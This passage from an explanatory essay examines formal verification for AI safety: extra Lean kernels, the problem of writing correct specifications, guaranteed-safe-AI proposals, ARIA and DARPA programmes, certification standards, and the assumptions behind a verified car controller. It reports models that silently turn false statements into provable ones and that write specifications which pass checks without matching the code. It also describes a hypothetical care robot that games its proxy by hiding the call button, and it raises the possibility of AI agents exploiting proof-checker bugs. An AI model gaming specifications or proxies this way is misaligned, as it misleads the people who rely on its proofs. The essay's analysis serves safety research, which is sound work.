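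Lean's developers have since made it easier to use several kernels at once. The command `lake check --paranoid` exports a proof and rechecks it with the official kernel and four others (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. Claude also wrote a proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction. The official Lean kernel checked this proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Because a bug in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, Breitner also used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the two versions agree.

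Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked. The Lean Language Reference nevertheless recommends treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious. The extra checks add little work for a proof of ordinary size but remain a problem for the largest proofs. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and says the current method of using external kernels does not scale that far.

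Bugs outside the kernel can mislead users too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in a function that extracts part of a text. The bug made Lean's editor show the check marks of a finished proof beside a nonsensical one. Check marks alone are therefore not enough to show that a proof from an untrusted source is valid.

### Is specification the new bottleneck?

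If a model can write a proof and software can check it, the main remaining task may be to state the right theorem. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company Runtime Verification sells verification work, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models of the system, and assumptions. Their example is a queue that several programs share. Before proving anything, someone has to decide whether the queue must keep items in order, whether it can run out of memory, and which operations another program can interrupt.

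Tolmach and Klaus cite several studies in which models did this work badly. In one, Claude had to describe how the database etcd implements Raft, a method by which several servers agree on shared data. Claude's description passed every check, but it closely resembled the one in the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, the descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code.

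Models can also turn a false claim into a provable one. In another study, a model had to translate the deliberately wrong step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45) into Lean. It declared x as a natural number, which made the step provable because no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The researchers saw this kind of silent correction in every specially trained translator they tested, and it was worst in those best at translating correct statements. In a third study, 89.5% of the Lean statements an agent wrote for graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics.

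These results show that an AI-written specification needs checking. Models can do some of this checking by testing specifications and trying to refute them.

### How models can test a specification

If a statement is false, a prover may be able to refute it. For example, substituting zeros refutes the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. EasyProver refuted a few of the industrial verification conditions, but it refuted none of the AEGIS statements and left nearly half of them unresolved. A failure to refute a statement is therefore weak evidence that it is true.

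The prover can test whether a theorem is empty by trying to derive a contradiction from its conditions alone. This is easy when the condition is 3ˣ = 5 for a whole number x, because the powers of 3 go from 1 to 3 to 9 and skip 5.

Refutation does not help when a theorem is true but too weak, like the AEGIS theorem about sorting that an unsorted output would satisfy. The test with a deliberately useless network can be adapted to such theorems. The model writes a wrong program, for example one that returns its input unchanged, and tries to prove the theorem for it. If the proof succeeds, the theorem is too weak. This catches an omission only if the model writes a wrong program that still satisfies the theorem.

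Models can also read a specification and compare it with the original request. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications for Verus programs in which AI judges missed about a quarter of the faulty ones. If three judges made independent mistakes at that rate, all three would miss only about one faulty specification in 64. But similar models probably overlook similar things, so the improvement would be smaller.

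Artificial Wasteland had AI agents compare its pages with the formal statements in its 26 Lean files. The agents found 13 places where a page claimed more than the file proved, and the site corrected these after rereading each one. They also found 20 more that the site left for later. All six kernels had accepted these files, so the agents found errors that no kernel could. The results do not show how many errors the agents missed.

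Tests like these can show that a specification is false, empty or too weak for a known purpose, but some choices depend on what the owner wants. A model can explain what happens if the shared queue returns items out of order, and it can write both versions of the theorem. Whether out-of-order items are acceptable depends on what the other programs do with them, which the model may not be able to find out.

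## What a safety claim about a whole AI system still rests on

The proofs so far cover parts of an AI system, such as a network, a controller or the software around them. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving limits on how a whole system affects the world.

### The proposal and its premises

A guaranteed safe system in their sense needs three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* sets out which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a limit on the probability that it doesn't:

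$$\Pr{}_{W}\big[\text{the system violates } S\big] \le p$$

Here W is the world model, S is the specification and p is the accepted risk. Without a world model, a specification can only relate inputs to outputs. For example, it can limit the dose a medical device sets, but not the drug's concentration in the patient's blood.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where a tester who stops after a limited time knows how much of the system's behaviour remains unchecked. Level 9 requires a sound limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read.

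The year before, in *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had argued that AI would soon make such proofs easy to produce. They want computer chips, drones and DNA synthesisers to perform only actions that come with a proof of safety. As with other machine-checked proofs, people would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

The combined case depends on four premises:

1. AI can find the proofs cheaply, and a simple program can check them.
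2. Someone can build a world model that includes every effect relevant to safety.
3. Someone can state formally what counts as harm.
4. The system and its surroundings behave as the model assumes.

If one of them fails, the proof may still be valid, but it no longer shows that the system is safe.

### Proof search is now cheap for many programs

Tegmark and Omohundro point out that checking a proof is easy, and the proof system Metamath has a checker with only 300 lines of Python. Finding one is hard because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expected language models to help by dividing proofs into smaller goals. If each extra symbol doubles the number of candidates, a 40-symbol proof has about 1.1 trillion candidates, while two separate 20-symbol proofs have about 2 million in total.

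Their evidence was that AI had proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. Dalrymple and colleagues were more cautious in 2024, writing that verifying even simple properties of software still took a great deal of specialist work, though AI might eventually do much of it.

The forecast has largely come true for ordinary programs, as EasyProver's results and Claude's proofs about compiled programs show.

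Tegmark and Omohundro expected that an AI would extract what a neural network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof, so the most powerful systems in use would generally not be neural networks. They argued that the rewritten code need not perform worse, because neural networks owe their success to being easy to train, and other kinds of program can run just as fast once the learning is done. But today's leading systems are still neural networks, and proofs based on understanding how a network works have covered only very small ones.

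They also argue that a proof of safety exists for every safe system. According to Gödel's completeness theorem, every statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, somebody must be able to violate any safety property that has no proof. This argument has limited practical use because the theorem does not limit the proof's length. The only proof that a language model never writes a certain word might have to cover more prompts than any computer could process.

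### Whether a world model can be good enough

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that the real world rarely fits into a formal model. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, measuring the starting conditions accurately enough for a strong guarantee would be very difficult. Tegmark and Omohundro hold instead that formal systems can precisely model physical, digital and even social systems.

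Biology is an especially hard case. Tegmark and Omohundro want molecule-designing AI to produce only molecules that are proven safe for humans. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares this kind of proposal to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

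One response is to prove a narrower claim. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the machine checks each order against a list of forbidden sequences, the proof only has to cover text comparison, not biology. But the proof gives no protection against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

Another reply is to use a conservative model, which allows a whole set of human behaviours rather than predicting one, so the proof has to cover all of them. Suppose an automated car follows another car, both at 30 metres per second. The model assumes only that the car ahead can slow by at most 8 metres per second every second, so it needs at least 56 metres to stop. The automated car takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second, so it needs 90 metres. A gap of 34 metres is therefore enough, even if the driver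 ahead brakes as hard as possible without warning.

The model leaves out the case where the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops at once. Allowing for this would require a gap of 90 metres, which other drivers would keep pulling into. A more conservative model is safer to rely on, but it can make the system impractical.

A verifier can also take uncertainty about the model into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

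$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001. The proof cannot supply ε, so someone has to estimate it from observations.

An older objection is that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes this warning from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. Future revisions to physics seem a smaller problem than the gaps in our knowledge of cells and people.

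Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough to model. This does not quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every possible plan. They finally reply that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but the assumptions could still be false.

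### Defining harm

Even a perfect world model would only predict what happens, so the specification has to define which outcomes count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases.

Two precise safety specifications can conflict. Suppose that without a certain drug, 100 of 1,000 patients would die. With the drug, 40 die, including 10 who would have survived without it. A specification that compares total deaths allows the drug, but one that forbids causing any death that would not otherwise have happened rules it out. A verifier can work with either, but people have to choose between them. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide through collective deliberation which risks are acceptable.

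Developers could instead use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that usually accompanies harm. For a care robot, this might be how often the patient calls for help. The robot could then meet its specification by moving the call button out of reach. Dalrymple and colleagues relate this to Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The proxy has to be more accurate for more capable systems.

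Learning the specification from people's choices has a different weakness, because several explanations can fit the same data. Someone who always takes the motorway may want to save time or may dislike traffic lights. We can't tell which from more records of the same choice, but the difference matters when the motorway is slow.

The fallback is to prove partial properties. For example, a specification can define a collision by the positions of the car and the pedestrian, without defining what a pedestrian looks like. The proof must then assume that the car's cameras and software locate pedestrians to within a certain error. This makes the specification possible, but the difficult part, recognizing pedestrians, becomes an assumption in the proof's model of the system.

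Verifying some useful properties requires hardly any model of the world. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with these before attempting requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct". One example is that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of AI chips that work only in a certain region or stop working after a certain date. Each property blocks a particular kind of misuse, but together they do not make a system safe. Someone with valid credentials could still commit fraud using an unexpired chip in a permitted region.

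### What ARIA and DARPA have funded

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple was its first director, and work began in mid-2024. The original plan was to show that AI could manage systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, with a "gatekeeper" that allowed only verified actions.

ARIA has since changed direction twice. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million call for a team to develop the machine-learning part and moved the money to tools for writing and checking formal models. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

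The second change was to the applications, where ARIA dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main focus, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The agency had hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but it now considers that hope disproved. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, though he remains an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*'s revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

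ARIA is now giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists 22 theory projects, one co-led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who worked on the crosswind-car proof. The programme is due to end in 2027.

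These decisions fit the premise that AI makes proofs easy to produce. They leave the premise about world models less tested, because software is much easier to describe exactly than a power grid. ARIA does not cite failed modelling as a reason for the change, and the existing projects on physical systems are continuing to their planned end. One project's team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

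The US defence research agency DARPA has worked on similar problems for longer. Ammann writes that in its HACMS programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

A later programme dealt with vehicles that contain learned components. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes its goal as "continual assurance", in which evidence gathered at design time is provisional and the system keeps updating it during use. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports on the first 18 months. A small test aircraft steered around an obstacle while taxiing and stopped when its camera image became noisy or obscured. Researchers at HRL Laboratories built a monitor that measures how far a vehicle's behaviour departs from its mathematical model. The programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said important work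 remained before anyone could use these technologies outside tests.

DARPA's *CLARA* is a newer programme that aims to integrate automated reasoning closely with machine learning, instead of attaching a reasoning tool to a language model afterwards. DARPA (2026) expected it to start on 22 June 2026. The programme's definition of assurance requires "strong explainability to humans" as well as logical proofs (DARPA, 2026), so a proof of 13 million lines that no one can follow would not meet it on its own.

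### What certifiers accept

A company that wants to use a verified network in a factory or an aircraft also has to satisfy safety standards. In their review of neural controllers at CERN, Fink and colleagues found that few standards deal with machine learning. IEC 61511, the standard for the process industry, does not consider neural networks for the systems that bring a plant to a safe state in an emergency, so it offers no set way to approve a network for that use, even if the network has been verified.

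Three newer documents do address machine learning: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029, and the technical report ISO/IEC 5469. All three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. Fink and colleagues describe the recommended process, in which a safety engineer identifies the risks, a control engineer turns them into a concrete requirement, and a formal-methods expert translates that requirement for the verifier. These specialists often have to repeat the process several times.

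Verification results can be misunderstood, as an example from a CERN cooling tower shows. The engineers wanted to know whether the network could ever choose a fan speed within a certain range. They asked the verifier to check the opposite, that the speed always stays outside the range. A counterexample would mean that the fan can reach the range, which was the answer they wanted. Someone who saw only "property violated" might think the controller had failed.

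In European aviation, EASA's ForMuLA study with Collins Aerospace examined formal methods as part of *learning assurance*, the agency's term for evidence that a developer has trained and tested a network properly. A proof can provide some of this evidence, but the developer still has to show that the data represent real operating conditions. The study is not a certification rule, and its example, the bearing-life estimator, is used only to guide maintenance. The study therefore does not show that EASA would accept a proof for a network that steers an aircraft.

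### The assumptions behind one verified controller

The crosswind car shows how much evidence a controller needs in addition to its proof. The theorem that the car stays within 3 units of the centre of the road relies on at least six assumptions:

| Assumption | Evidence before use | Check during use |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is off by at most 0.25 | Comparison with measured positions on a test track | A second sensor of a different type |
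| The wind shifts by at most 1 per step | Wind records from the road | An alarm if a reading is too far from the prediction |
| The car moves as the equations state | Test drives on dry, wet and icy roads | The same alarm |
| The deployed program matches the verified network | Comparison of outputs; a margin for rounding | A check that the stored weights are unchanged |
| The controller acts at every step | Measurement of its longest running time | A timer that detects missed steps |
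| The car starts at rest in the centre, with no wind | Operating instructions | A lock that prevents any other start |

The alarm can use the same equations as the proof. If s and s′ are the last two readings and c is the steering command, the model predicts that the next reading will be 2s′ − s + c, apart from sensor errors and a new shift in the wind. The alarm measures the difference between the actual reading s″ and this prediction:

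$$r = s'' - (2s' - s + c) = \varepsilon'' - 2\varepsilon' + \varepsilon + \delta$$

Each ε is the error in one reading, and δ is the latest shift in the wind. If the assumptions hold, the size of r is at most 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 2. A larger value proves that at least one assumption has failed, though not which one.

The alarm can also miss a failure. If the sensor always reads 1 unit too high, the errors in the formula cancel, and r never exceeds 1. The car can then be off the road, up to 3.25 units from the centre, while its readings stay below 2.25. Only an independent measurement of the position would reveal this. Ice that halves the effect of steering can also go unnoticed while the steering commands are small.

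Supporting the wind assumption takes a lot of data. Suppose the records cover 100,000 steps without a shift larger than 1. If the steps are independent, we can be 95% confident that larger shifts occur in fewer than 3 steps in 100,000. At ten steps per second, an hour's drive has 36,000 steps, so the chance that the assumption holds throughout could be as low as 34%. Raising that lower bound to 99% would take about 12 days of records without a larger shift. Even 12 days may not be enough, because gusts tend to come in groups and the steps are therefore not independent. A larger shift does not necessarily push the car off the road, but the proof no longer rules that out.

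Hardware faults can matter just as quickly. If the car moves from 1 unit left of the centre to 1 unit right and the controller then misses a step, the car reaches 3 units right even if the wind stays the same. Rounding is easier to allow for, because proving a limit of 1.2 for the network instead of the required 1.25 leaves a margin of 0.05 for rounding errors. Deliberate interference is harder to rule out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

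When a check fails, a backup system has to take over. Dalrymple and colleagues propose one with a smaller specification that relies on weaker assumptions. For the crosswind car, the backup might only have to stop the car within a certain distance. It would need its own proof, which could not assume the position sensor works, because a faulty sensor may be the reason the backup took over.
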